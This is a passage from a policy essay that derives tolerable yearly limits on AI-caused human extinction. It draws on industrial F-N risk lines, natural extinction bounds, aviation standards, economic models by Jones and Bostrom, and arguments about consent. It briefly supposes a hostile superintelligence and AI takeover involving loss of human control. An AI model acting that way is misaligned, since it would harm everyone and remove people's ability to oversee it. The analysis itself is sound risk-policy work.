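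The closest thing to a revealed preference about human extinction comes from nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. On those figures, the risk that year was at least 3 × 10^-4. Governments kept their weapons afterwards, so on Starr's reasoning humanity accepts a risk of this size, but it is more plausible that most people had no say. Starr's method also depends on society correcting its mistakes after an accident, which would be impossible after extinction.

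### Extending F-N lines to eight billion deaths

A limit on societal risk does take account of how many people die together. The British line for major industrial sites can be extended to extinction as follows:

1. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people is 2 × 10^-4 a year.
2. HSE's chemical guidance lowers the frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, so the limit at N deaths is 10^-2/N.
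3. For eight billion deaths, 10^-2/(8 × 10^9) is about 10^-12 a year.

Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, show a second line, a hundred times lower, below which the risk is broadly acceptable. This second line gives about 10^-14.

The Dutch limit for industrial sites falls much faster as the number of deaths rises. In its textbook, TU Delft writes these limits as C/N^α, where N is the number of deaths, C is the limit for one or more deaths, and α is the steepness. The British limit has C = 10^-2 and α = 1, which TU Delft calls risk neutral. The Dutch limit has C = 10^-3 and α = 2, which it calls risk averse, because an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. For eight billion deaths, the Dutch limit is 10^-3/(6.4 × 10^19), or about 2 × 10^-23 a year.

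The two results differ by a factor of 80 billion, mostly because the lines have different slopes. If the British line kept its starting point of 50 deaths but had the Dutch slope, it would give 8 × 10^-21, which is 160 million times lower than the actual British result. A slope of 1.5 would give 10^-16. The choice of line matters much less for the accidents that regulators had in mind. At 1,000 deaths, the British limit is 10^-5 and the Dutch limit is 10^-9, a difference of a factor of 10,000.

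Nicholls and Smith draw the British line only from 1 to 1,000 deaths, so extending it to extinction means going nearly seven powers of ten past its upper end. HSE took its starting point from the Canvey Island decision, but we cannot infer from that decision what ministers would have thought about an accident that killed everyone.

Another difficulty is that both lines apply to a single site. If 1,000 British sites each just met the limit, an accident that killed 50 or more people would happen at one of them about once every five years. Someone who compared AI with the whole chemical industry rather than with one chemical works could therefore argue for a limit 1,000 times higher, about 10^-9.

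Dutch engineers made the link between national and local limits explicit. They proposed a criterion for the whole country:

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ 100 × β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year, and σ(N) is its standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies from year to year. The weight k, usually 3, makes the limit stricter for rare, large accidents. For example, a hazard that kills one person every 100 years and one that kills 100 people every 10,000 years both cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. Dividing the national allowance among 1,000 sites, with β at 0.03, gives C = 10^-3, which matches the Dutch limit for industrial sites. With only one source of risk, C would be 1 and the limit for extinction would rise to about 2 × 10^-20.

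Some lines also stop at a maximum number of deaths. If a regulator allowed no accident that killed more people than that, however rare, the limit for extinction would be zero, and no developer could show that it had met that limit.

### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

The steep Dutch slope rests on the view that losing 1,000 people in one explosion is worse than losing them one at a time in traffic. This is a common intuition, but Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, reports that many people consider the extra aversion irrational or even morally repugnant. Most people who die early do not die in disasters. Money a regulator spends on preventing one large accident can't be spent on preventing small ones, so giving large accidents extra weight can increase total deaths.

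Slovic and colleagues doubted that any formula based only on the number of deaths could measure an accident's effect on society, and concluded that such formulas should not guide policy. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and higher construction costs. Slovic and colleagues also asked 21 women to judge ten imaginary accidents. The number of deaths predicted how much grief the women expected, but not how worried they would be or how much effort they wanted to put into preventing a repeat. Those depended more on whether the accident suggested that something was wrong with the technology.

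This weakens the case for using a steep slope for extinction. Public distress, political turmoil and lost confidence in an industry are reasons to give a large accident more weight than its death toll alone would, but they all require survivors. Extinction may deserve extra weight for a different reason, because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. Kent's stricter limit of 10^-22 a year rests on that argument. But the engineers who drew the Dutch line were not counting future generations, so their slope would give those generations the right weight only by coincidence.

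### The natural risk of extinction

Another option is to compare AI with the extinction risk that humanity already faces from nature. Nobody can observe how often humans go extinct, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how high the natural risk could be, given how long people have survived. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which gives these bounds:

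- At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.
- At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower.
- The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years. With that longer record, the second bound falls to 1 in 870,000, or about 10^-6.

The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described could distort this record too, because a species that died out early could not date its own fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the effect is probably small. If humans became capable of science through a single chance event, correcting for the effect less than doubles the bounds. A species at high risk of extinction would have to become capable of science unusually quickly, before it died out, so its scientists would look back on a short history. The record would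 be misleading only if this transition took a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

The natural risk of extinction may be far below these bounds. Asteroids large enough to severely disrupt photosynthesis strike about once every 15 million years, or 7 × 10^-8 a year, and some humans might survive one. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about 3 × 10^-8 a year. These frequencies are consistent with Kent's figure of 10^-8 to 10^-9 a year for extinction by an asteroid. Russell's limits for AI span the same range.

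A regulator would be mistaken to use one of the upper bounds as its limit, because the bounds depend on the length of the record as well as on the danger. If the oldest known human fossils were only 20,000 years old, the bound would be ten times higher and so would the limit for AI, although asteroids would be no more common. The asteroid figure avoids this problem because it is based on estimates of the hazard itself.

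Even a good estimate of the natural risk of extinction would not determine how much additional risk is acceptable. The asteroid test would let AI add as much risk as asteroids do, whereas the NRC wanted reactors to add no more than 0.1% to comparable risks. Applying that 0.1% to the tightest bound on natural extinction, 10^-6 a year, gives a limit of 10^-9 a year. A lower estimate of the natural risk would lower the limit.

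### Aviation and other industries

Aviation's limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing is 10^-9 per flight-hour. Because it is set per hour, it is less strict than it looks next to the limits on individual risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) converts it to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight, which is about 9 × 10^-6 a year. Russell's strictest figure for AI, one in a billion a year, is nearly 9,000 times stricter because it applies the same number to a year instead of an hour.

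An AI developer would need to decide what corresponds to a flight-hour. If it counted each running copy of a model as a separate aircraft, a limit of 10^-9 per hour would allow about nine expected catastrophes from a million copies running for a year. Aviation can use an hourly limit because each crash kills only the people on one aircraft and some on the ground, and the rest of the industry carries on. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year, the same limit would allow one catastrophic failure every ten years on average.

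Treating all AI as one aircraft in continuous flight gives a limit of 9 × 10^-6 a year, but this still assumes that extinction is no worse than a plane crash. If a crash kills 200 people, reducing the limit in proportion to the number of deaths gives about 2 × 10^-13 a year, close to the result from the British F-N line.

*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares several industries' limits on events that kill 1,000 people or more. The maximum tolerable frequencies range from 10^-4 to 10^-10 a year, and the broadly acceptable levels are generally about a hundred times lower. The institute chose 1,000 deaths because Anthropic used that number to define a catastrophe, and it thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than these ranges. If the maximum tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction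 is 10^-11 to 10^-17 a year.

The wide range is not surprising. Koessler and colleagues cite several sources, including a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues, showing that thresholds vary between industries and countries. Fischhoff reports that a survey by the US Environmental Protection Agency found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. Campos and colleagues nevertheless want AI developers to follow the norms of other industries or justify any significant departure, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. It is reasonable to make developers justify a departure, but this rule leaves them free to choose among very different norms.

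### What the spread of results means

The table shows each result as a yearly limit on extinction, with the expected deaths it would allow in a population of eight billion.

| Method | Yearly limit | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| British individual risk, upper line | 10^-4 | 800,000 |
| British individual risk, lower line | 10^-6 | 8,000 |
| Dutch individual risk, β from 0.1 to 0.01 | 10^-5 to 10^-6 | 80,000 to 8,000 |
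| Starr's ratio applied to disease, with no extra allowance for benefits | 10^-5 | 80,000 |
| Upper bounds on natural extinction | 7 × 10^-5 to 10^-6 | 560,000 to 8,000 |
| Kent's estimate for asteroids | 10^-8 to 10^-9 | 80 to 8 |
| Aviation, one aircraft in continuous flight | 9 × 10^-6 | 70,000 |
| Aviation, scaled from 200 deaths | 2 × 10^-13 | 0.002 |
| British F-N line | 10^-12 | 0.01 |
| British F-N line, broadly acceptable | 10^-14 | 0.0001 |
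| IAPS range, scaled from 1,000 deaths | 10^-11 to 10^-17 | 0.1 to 10^-7 |
| Dutch F-N line, one source of risk | 2 × 10^-20 | 10^-10 |
| Dutch F-N line | 2 × 10^-23 | 10^-13 |

The highest and lowest limits differ by nearly 19 powers of ten. Most of this gap comes from how each method treats the number of deaths, so better accident statistics would not narrow it much. Methods that ignore the number of deaths give limits of about 10^-4 to 10^-6. Those that lower the limit in proportion to deaths mostly give 10^-11 to 10^-17, and those that lower it in proportion to the square of deaths give 10^-20 or less. A regulator that chooses one of these methods is deciding how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose one person, even if it presents the result as an engineering standard.

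The results are more useful as an upper limit. Except for Starr's discredited cube rule and the example of nuclear weapons, none of these methods allows a yearly extinction risk above 10^-4. That limit follows from giving each person the minimum protection that British regulators already expect from a factory or a reactor. Deriving it requires no special concern for humanity's future or aversion to large accidents.

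The lowest limits are of little use as compliance targets, because the chance of a flaw in the developer's safety argument would exceed them. Even if that chance were one in a million, and a flaw carried a 1% chance of extinction, the resulting risk of extinction would be 10,000 times the limit from the British F-N line.

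## Deriving a limit from costs and benefits

Limits scaled up from those for factories, floods and asteroids mostly leave out AI's potential benefits. Cost-benefit analysis, which Posner applied to colliders, includes them. A regulator using this method would accept a risk of extinction as long as the expected benefit of going ahead exceeded the expected loss. The limit is the break-even probability, at which the two are equal.

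### The break-even calculation

The calculation needs a money value for a life. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of about that size. The break-even risk then follows in three steps:

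1. Extinction would kill eight billion people. At $10 million each, the loss is $8 × 10^16.
2. Suppose AI brings benefits worth $1 trillion, or $10^12, a year.
3. Dividing the benefit by the loss gives 1.25 × 10^-5 a year, or one in 80,000.

An annual limit of one in 80,000 is in the middle of the region that HSE calls tolerable for a member of the public, and it is 1,250 times higher than Russell's limit. For the average person, it means accepting that risk of death each year in return for $125.

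The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 × 10^-5 |
| Benefit of $100 billion a year | 1.25 × 10^-6 |
| Benefit of $10 trillion a year | 1.25 × 10^-4 |
| $16.5 million per life | 7.6 × 10^-6 |
| $7 million per life | 1.8 × 10^-5 |
| $1 million per life | 1.25 × 10^-4 |
| 10^16 future people counted equally | 10^-11 |

The values of $7 million and $16.5 million are the ends of the US Department of Transportation's range, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The value also varies by country, according to the forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* A worldwide average might be nearer $1 million, which would raise the limit tenfold. But a regulator who used that figure would be treating people's poverty as a reason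 to expose them to more danger.

The break-even probability also depends on when the risk occurs. If all the risk came at launch and the benefits then continued for 40 years, the break-even probability for the launch would be 5 × 10^-4.

A break-even figure is the highest probability of extinction that a regulator could justify, because at that level society gains nothing by going ahead. The figure also doesn't account for how the gains and risks are distributed. Shareholders in a few companies might receive much of the $1 trillion, while everyone in the world would bear the risk.

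The method is unreliable for large risks. People who would accept $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death would not usually sell their lives for $10 million. At $10 million per life, a 10% chance of extinction would cost about 70 times the world's yearly economic output. An analyst comparing large risks with very large benefits has to model how much extra wealth improves people's lives.

### Charles Jones's models

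Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built two models of this kind. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, first supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society chooses how many years to run it. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Dividing a growth rate of 10% by 6 gives a maximum starting risk of about 1.7% a year.

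That is over 1,000 times higher than the limit for a $1 trillion benefit, but the two calculations are consistent. A permanent 10% rise in consumption gives the average American $4,000 a year, or $160,000 over 40 years, which is 1.6% of $10 million.

As people get richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose by dying, so v rises and at some point society should stop. How soon depends on a parameter, γ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. Jones gives these results for an extinction risk of 1% a year:

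| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, society should never start, whichever of the three values is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

In his second model, the risk comes only once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

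| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. On Jones's figures, an American already has six-sevenths of the greatest well-being that consumption can provide. Infinite wealth would supply the last seventh. Gaining all of that seventh would justify a 14% risk, but ordinary growth would provide half of it anyway.

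Longer lives change the answer much more because they don't lose value in the same way. Jones gives each future year 2% less weight than the last. One percentage point is for the death rate and the other is for discounting, after allowing for births. The whole future is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at today's weight. Halving the death rate reduces the 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about as much as 50 years for certain, so longer lives alone justify an extinction risk of about 25%.

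Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit. If AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, and γ is 2, reducing the discount rate to slightly below zero (net of births) lowers the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%. The second result assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would eventually halve it anyway, much of the reason for taking the risk would disappear.

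Jones concedes that he left out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that many people would want a stricter limit for extinction. Other economists reach much lower limits with different assumptions about risk aversion. The newsletter Faster, Please! describes a model in which the acceptable risk is below one in 100,000 if people are as risk-averse as research suggests.

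### What to spend on reducing the risk

A limit doesn't determine how hard a developer should try to get below it. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

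The best amount to spend depends on how much it reduces the risk. In his main example, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of its output each year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation of the same size, the figure rises to 29.5%.

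Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Counting only people now alive, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or the money would have had little effect. These results support a rule like ALARP. But the remaining 0.67% can't be read as a tolerable level of risk, because Jones doesn't include the option of not building the AI.

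### Counting only people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts longer lives at the centre of the calculation. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability p of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when

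(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any p below 97%. Even if AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die.

The 97% figure assumes that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom's more detailed models allow people to wait while researchers make it safer. Waiting has a cost, because some people die before the launch. In the simplest of these models, launching immediately is best only if the risk is at or below

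p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m1 is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The rate at which the risk from AI falls as people wait is r. The formula gives these limits:

| Yearly fall in AI risk while people wait | Highest risk at which to launch immediately |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

A developer that could halve the risk of extinction by waiting a year should not launch when that risk is 20%, even if it cares only about people alive today.

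The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its yearly death rate of one in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year worldwide. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. The rate is lower because most people now alive will not die for decades. With a death rate of 0.8%, the limit drops from 19% to about 6% if the AI risk falls by 10% a year, and from 3.4% to about 1% if the risk halves each year.

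In Bostrom's model, discounting future years of life at 3% a year reduces the 97% limit to about 44%. A higher quality of life after the launch usually favours launching sooner, while risk aversion favours waiting. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can make faster progress on safety once they have the system to study.

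These limits apply only to extinction. Bostrom points out that the tolerable probability of building a hostile superintelligence could be even higher, because such a system might not kill everyone. A calculation based on years of life gives no weight to the loss of human control in itself, so it is a poor basis for a limit on the probability of AI takeover.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical waste*. He argued that each year of delay in developing advanced technology wastes a vast number of possible lives, because people could eventually settle much of the reachable universe. He nevertheless concluded that utilitarians who count all those lives should put safety far ahead of speed, since a delay loses only a small part of the future that extinction would lose entirely.

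If humanity could survive for another billion years, as Kent assumed in his collider calculation, a one-year delay would lose about a billionth of the future. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 10^-9, and a reduction of one percentage point would justify waiting ten million years. In Bostrom's 2026 model, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by roughly two percentage points to benefit people now alive. That is about 20 million times the reduction required in the first calculation, because existing people may die while they wait, whereas future generations would lose almost nothing.

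The two papers therefore address different moral questions rather than disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. Replying to critics on LessWrong, Bostrom explains that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but regards it as one possible part of a more complicated view.

A regulator could also discount future lives, giving them some weight but less than present lives. If the population stays constant and each year counts for 1% less than the year before, the whole future is worth about three times as much as the remaining lives of people now alive. The break-even limit for a $1 trillion benefit would then fall from 1.25 × 10^-5 to about 4 × 10^-6. With a discount rate of 0.1%, it would be about 5 × 10^-7. With no discounting and 10^16 future people, it would be 10^-11. The choice of discount rate can therefore affect the limit far more than any dispute about the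 value of a statistical life.

### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't count at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They estimate that a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley then value the benefit to Americans alone, using deliberately cautious figures:

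1. If each American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in a global catastrophe, the programme saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost, using the Department of Transportation's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The reduction in risk is the weakest number, which Shulman and Thornley base on judgement rather than measurement.

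The same arithmetic is less strict when a regulator uses it to set a limit. If removing 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth $1.27 trillion to Americans, then a project that added the same risk would break even if it brought them $1.27 trillion in benefits, about 4.5% of annual US output. Spread over a decade, the added risk is 10^-4 a year, which is HSE's upper limit for the public. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore support large spending on safety and still allow a risk that other regulators would find barely tolerable.

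Shulman and Thornley oppose basing government policy on the idea that losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. They think it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies that could rebuild civilisation. Very cautious regulation could also deny people cures for diseases. Voters would reject such a policy, so Shulman and Thornley want people who care about the distant future to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is a reason to be wary of extinction limits like 10^-11, which hardly any useful AI system could meet.

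### The case for faster progress

The strongest reason to accept more risk is that people are dying now. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, a ten-year delay would mean about 620 million more deaths. The old, the sick and the poor would lose most by waiting, and Bostrom argues that a society that prioritizes the worst off should therefore launch sooner than his main calculations imply.

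AI might also protect humanity from other dangers, which is part of Aaronson's case for accepting a 2% risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from launching AI with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Waiting is worthwhile until another year would reduce the AI risk by less than the yearly risk from everything else. For example, if other dangers had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year and each year of waiting removed a tenth of the remaining AI risk, the best time to launch would be when the AI risk had fallen to about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

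A pause could also go wrong. Bostrom lists many ways, including secret military projects, a temporary ban that becomes permanent, and computing power that builds up during the pause and makes later progress more sudden. A regulator that compares launching now with a perfectly managed delay would underestimate the risks of waiting.

The main reply is that waiting may preserve most of the benefit. Suppose launching now had a 20% chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths. If ten more years of research reduced that chance to 5%, the expected deaths would be about 400 million from AI and 620 million from the delay, or about one billion in total. Waiting would save lives even if future generations counted for nothing. If the research reduced the risk only to 15%, the total would be about 1.8 billion, and launching now would be better. Nobody knows how much safer ten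 years of research would make AI, and the dispute depends heavily on that.

*The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) adds the option of a pause to Jones's model. In 2025, Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that pausing was best in some cases where his original results had not shown this.

A second reply is that the relevant benefit of a dangerous system is only what it offers beyond the safest way of getting similar results. If less capable AI tools could provide 90% of a $1 trillion yearly benefit at no risk of extinction, only the remaining $100 billion could justify the dangerous system, and the break-even limit would fall to 1.25 × 10^-6 a year. Bostrom accepts a version of this point when he says that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could make a much longer wait worthwhile.

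Other dangers to humanity may also be too small to justify hurrying. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* considers literal extinction from other causes very unlikely for decades, and concludes that the world should coordinate a long pause while researchers work on safety. If other causes had only a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity each year, the launch risk in the earlier example would have to fall to about 0.001%, instead of 1%.

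Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects to how Bostrom measures people's interests. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this guess, but a regulator could commission one. Many people also care about their descendants and about humanity's survival, which a count of their own years of life leaves out. He also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent.

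### Very small probabilities and very large losses

All these calculations multiply a probability by a loss. Häggström hesitates to rely on this step when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast. The classic example is the wager of Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs anything a person could give up on earth. By the same logic, anyone who described a large enough disaster could demand any sacrifice to prevent it.

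Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, counting only people now alive. With Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 possible future people on Earth, the same probability gives 10 billion expected deaths. Bostrom's larger estimates include people living in other galaxies and minds running on computers, and some are so large that even a probability of 10^-30 would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström notes that taking these numbers literally would make it impractical to cross a street. He is sympathetic to longtermism, the view that the distant future matters greatly. But he calls it "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI, because the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

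That answer is convincing at the levels of risk many experts estimate. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. One can think that worthwhile without relying on a minuscule probability or counting people not yet born.

The objection has more force against very low limits. A road safety agency can check its expected deaths against the number of people who die each year. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction works out to 8,000 expected deaths, but either nobody would die or everyone would. Expected deaths are one way to weigh that gamble, and a regulator could reasonably use another.

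A regulator could not ignore every risk below 10^-6, because a thousand AI releases at 10^-7 each would add up to a risk of 10^-4.

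## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

A patient may refuse an operation even when the odds favour it, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs the patient whether or not the operation succeeds. Cost-benefit analysis leaves out this kind of wrong. Even if people would gain on average from taking a risk, it doesn't follow that anyone is entitled to take it for them.

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline, but the driver does give them the choice. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few if any of the other eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk.

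### A veto for each person

Doctors obtain informed consent by telling a patient about the risks and letting the patient refuse. Häggström reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found a dilemma in extending this practice to large engineering projects. If each affected person has a veto, a single refusal stops the project. Even if only one person in a million objected to a new AI system, that would be 8,000 people worldwide. Such vetoes would have blocked most of the technology that made the world richer. But without a veto, some people will bear a risk they refused. Hansson would not call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

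Somebody who dislikes living near a chemical plant can sometimes move away, but nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction from AI. Young children cannot consent to that risk. A ban on advanced AI would also affect people who did not agree to it, including patients who might otherwise have lived long enough to benefit from new treatments. Many philosophers think it is worse to put someone in danger than to fail to provide a benefit, which is a reason to prioritize the people AI would endanger over those who would miss its benefits. Bostrom, who compares launching superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition, gives that distinction little weight.

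Häggström concludes that medical informed consent does not suit decisions of this size. He still thinks AI companies need the collective consent of the population, which would require elections in which AI risk was the central issue and voters understood the subject. He saw neither in August 2025. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that most claimed a basic understanding of AI, but few claimed advanced knowledge, and 44% had used it little or not at all. Voters can decide how much danger they would accept without knowing how a model works, but they need a credible estimate of the danger.

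### Justifying the risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism falls between giving everyone a veto and simply adding up gains and losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person's objection can therefore be overruled only if it is unreasonable. Scanlon also considers each person's objection separately, so a developer can't override one person's serious complaint by adding up small benefits to millions of others.

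Johann Frick applied the theory to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), arguing that we should usually judge people's objections by their prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Suppose a vaccine protects every child from a common and deadly disease but causes a fatal reaction in one child in a million, and nobody can predict which one. A vaccination programme will kill some children, yet a doctor can justify it to every parent in advance because it makes each child safer.

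For AI, this test can be much stricter than cost-benefit analysis. The break-even risk of 1.25 × 10^-5 a year depends on an average gain of $125 a person. At the same value per life, a farmer who gets only $10 a year from AI benefits on balance only if the risk is below 10^-6 a year, and someone who gets nothing has reason to reject any risk. To pass the test, a developer would have to spread the benefits more widely or make the system safer. Much longer lives could be worth the risk to nearly everyone, as Bostrom argues, provided that life-extending treatments reached nearly everyone. Even then, a person could reasonably object if a slower and safer route would bring most of the benefit.

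Contractualism counts each person's objection separately, so a person has the same complaint against a one-in-a-million risk of death whether it threatens only them or all of humanity. The theory therefore supports a ceiling on individual risk, like the HSE lines, but does not directly support the much lower limits that Kent and the Dutch engineers derived from the number of deaths. On the usual reading, people who will never be born because humanity died out have no complaint.

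### Experts estimate and society decides

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, AI Now Institute, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, who tried to infer acceptable risks from accident statistics, thought a democracy should decide which risks to accept. He held that technologists should only estimate the size of a risk, and that society, through its elected representatives and regulators, should decide whether to tolerate it. He regarded it as a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision as well.

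The British decision on Canvey Island roughly followed this division. Starr went a little further than his rule suggests by proposing numerical limits for reactors. The NRC's commissioners considered his numbers but chose others, so the decision stayed with the public body.

The division is harder to maintain for AI. Experts disagree so widely about the chance of extinction that an official who picks which expert to believe may, in effect, decide whether a system passes. Someone must also choose which events count and over what period, and those choices are partly moral. Starr's rule works best when society makes these choices first and gives the experts a well-defined quantity to estimate.

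Khlaaf and Myers West write that AI companies and safety organisations now do both jobs. They criticise company policies that promise a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or stating a probability. Safety engineers, by contrast, use fixed levels of reliability. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

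They also object to how Google DeepMind uses a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An engineer writes one to show that a system meets an existing limit, but DeepMind's policy derives the safety target from the safety case. This objection is serious because a company that sets the target while arguing for its own product can choose a target the product will meet.

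### Whether fear of extinction weakens limits

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that talk of "existential" risk has helped to weaken established limits. They are mainly concerned with the military. In their account, AI companies and their allies present AI as so powerful that the United States must get it before China does. This makes ordinary safety engineering look like a dangerous delay, and armed forces adopt systems that would fail the tests they apply to other equipment.

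Yet several of the people most worried about extinction want much stricter limits than regulators use elsewhere. Russell's limit, for example, is one in 100 million a year. Häggström thinks developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small, so a lack of good estimates would count against release. Neither wants AI exempted from ordinary safety rules. Khlaaf and Myers West also quote the US vice-president, JD Vance, dismissing "hand-wringing about safety", but he was arguing for ignoring such fears.

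Someone who believes AI could kill everyone has reason to want a strict limit if they think restraint would reduce the danger, but may want to build the system first if they expect a less careful rival to build it anyway. Khlaaf and Myers West make a good case against the second view, but they don't distinguish enough among the people who warn about extinction. They largely agree with Russell about who should decide, since he has also asked governments to set the limits.

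### The companies' answers in New York

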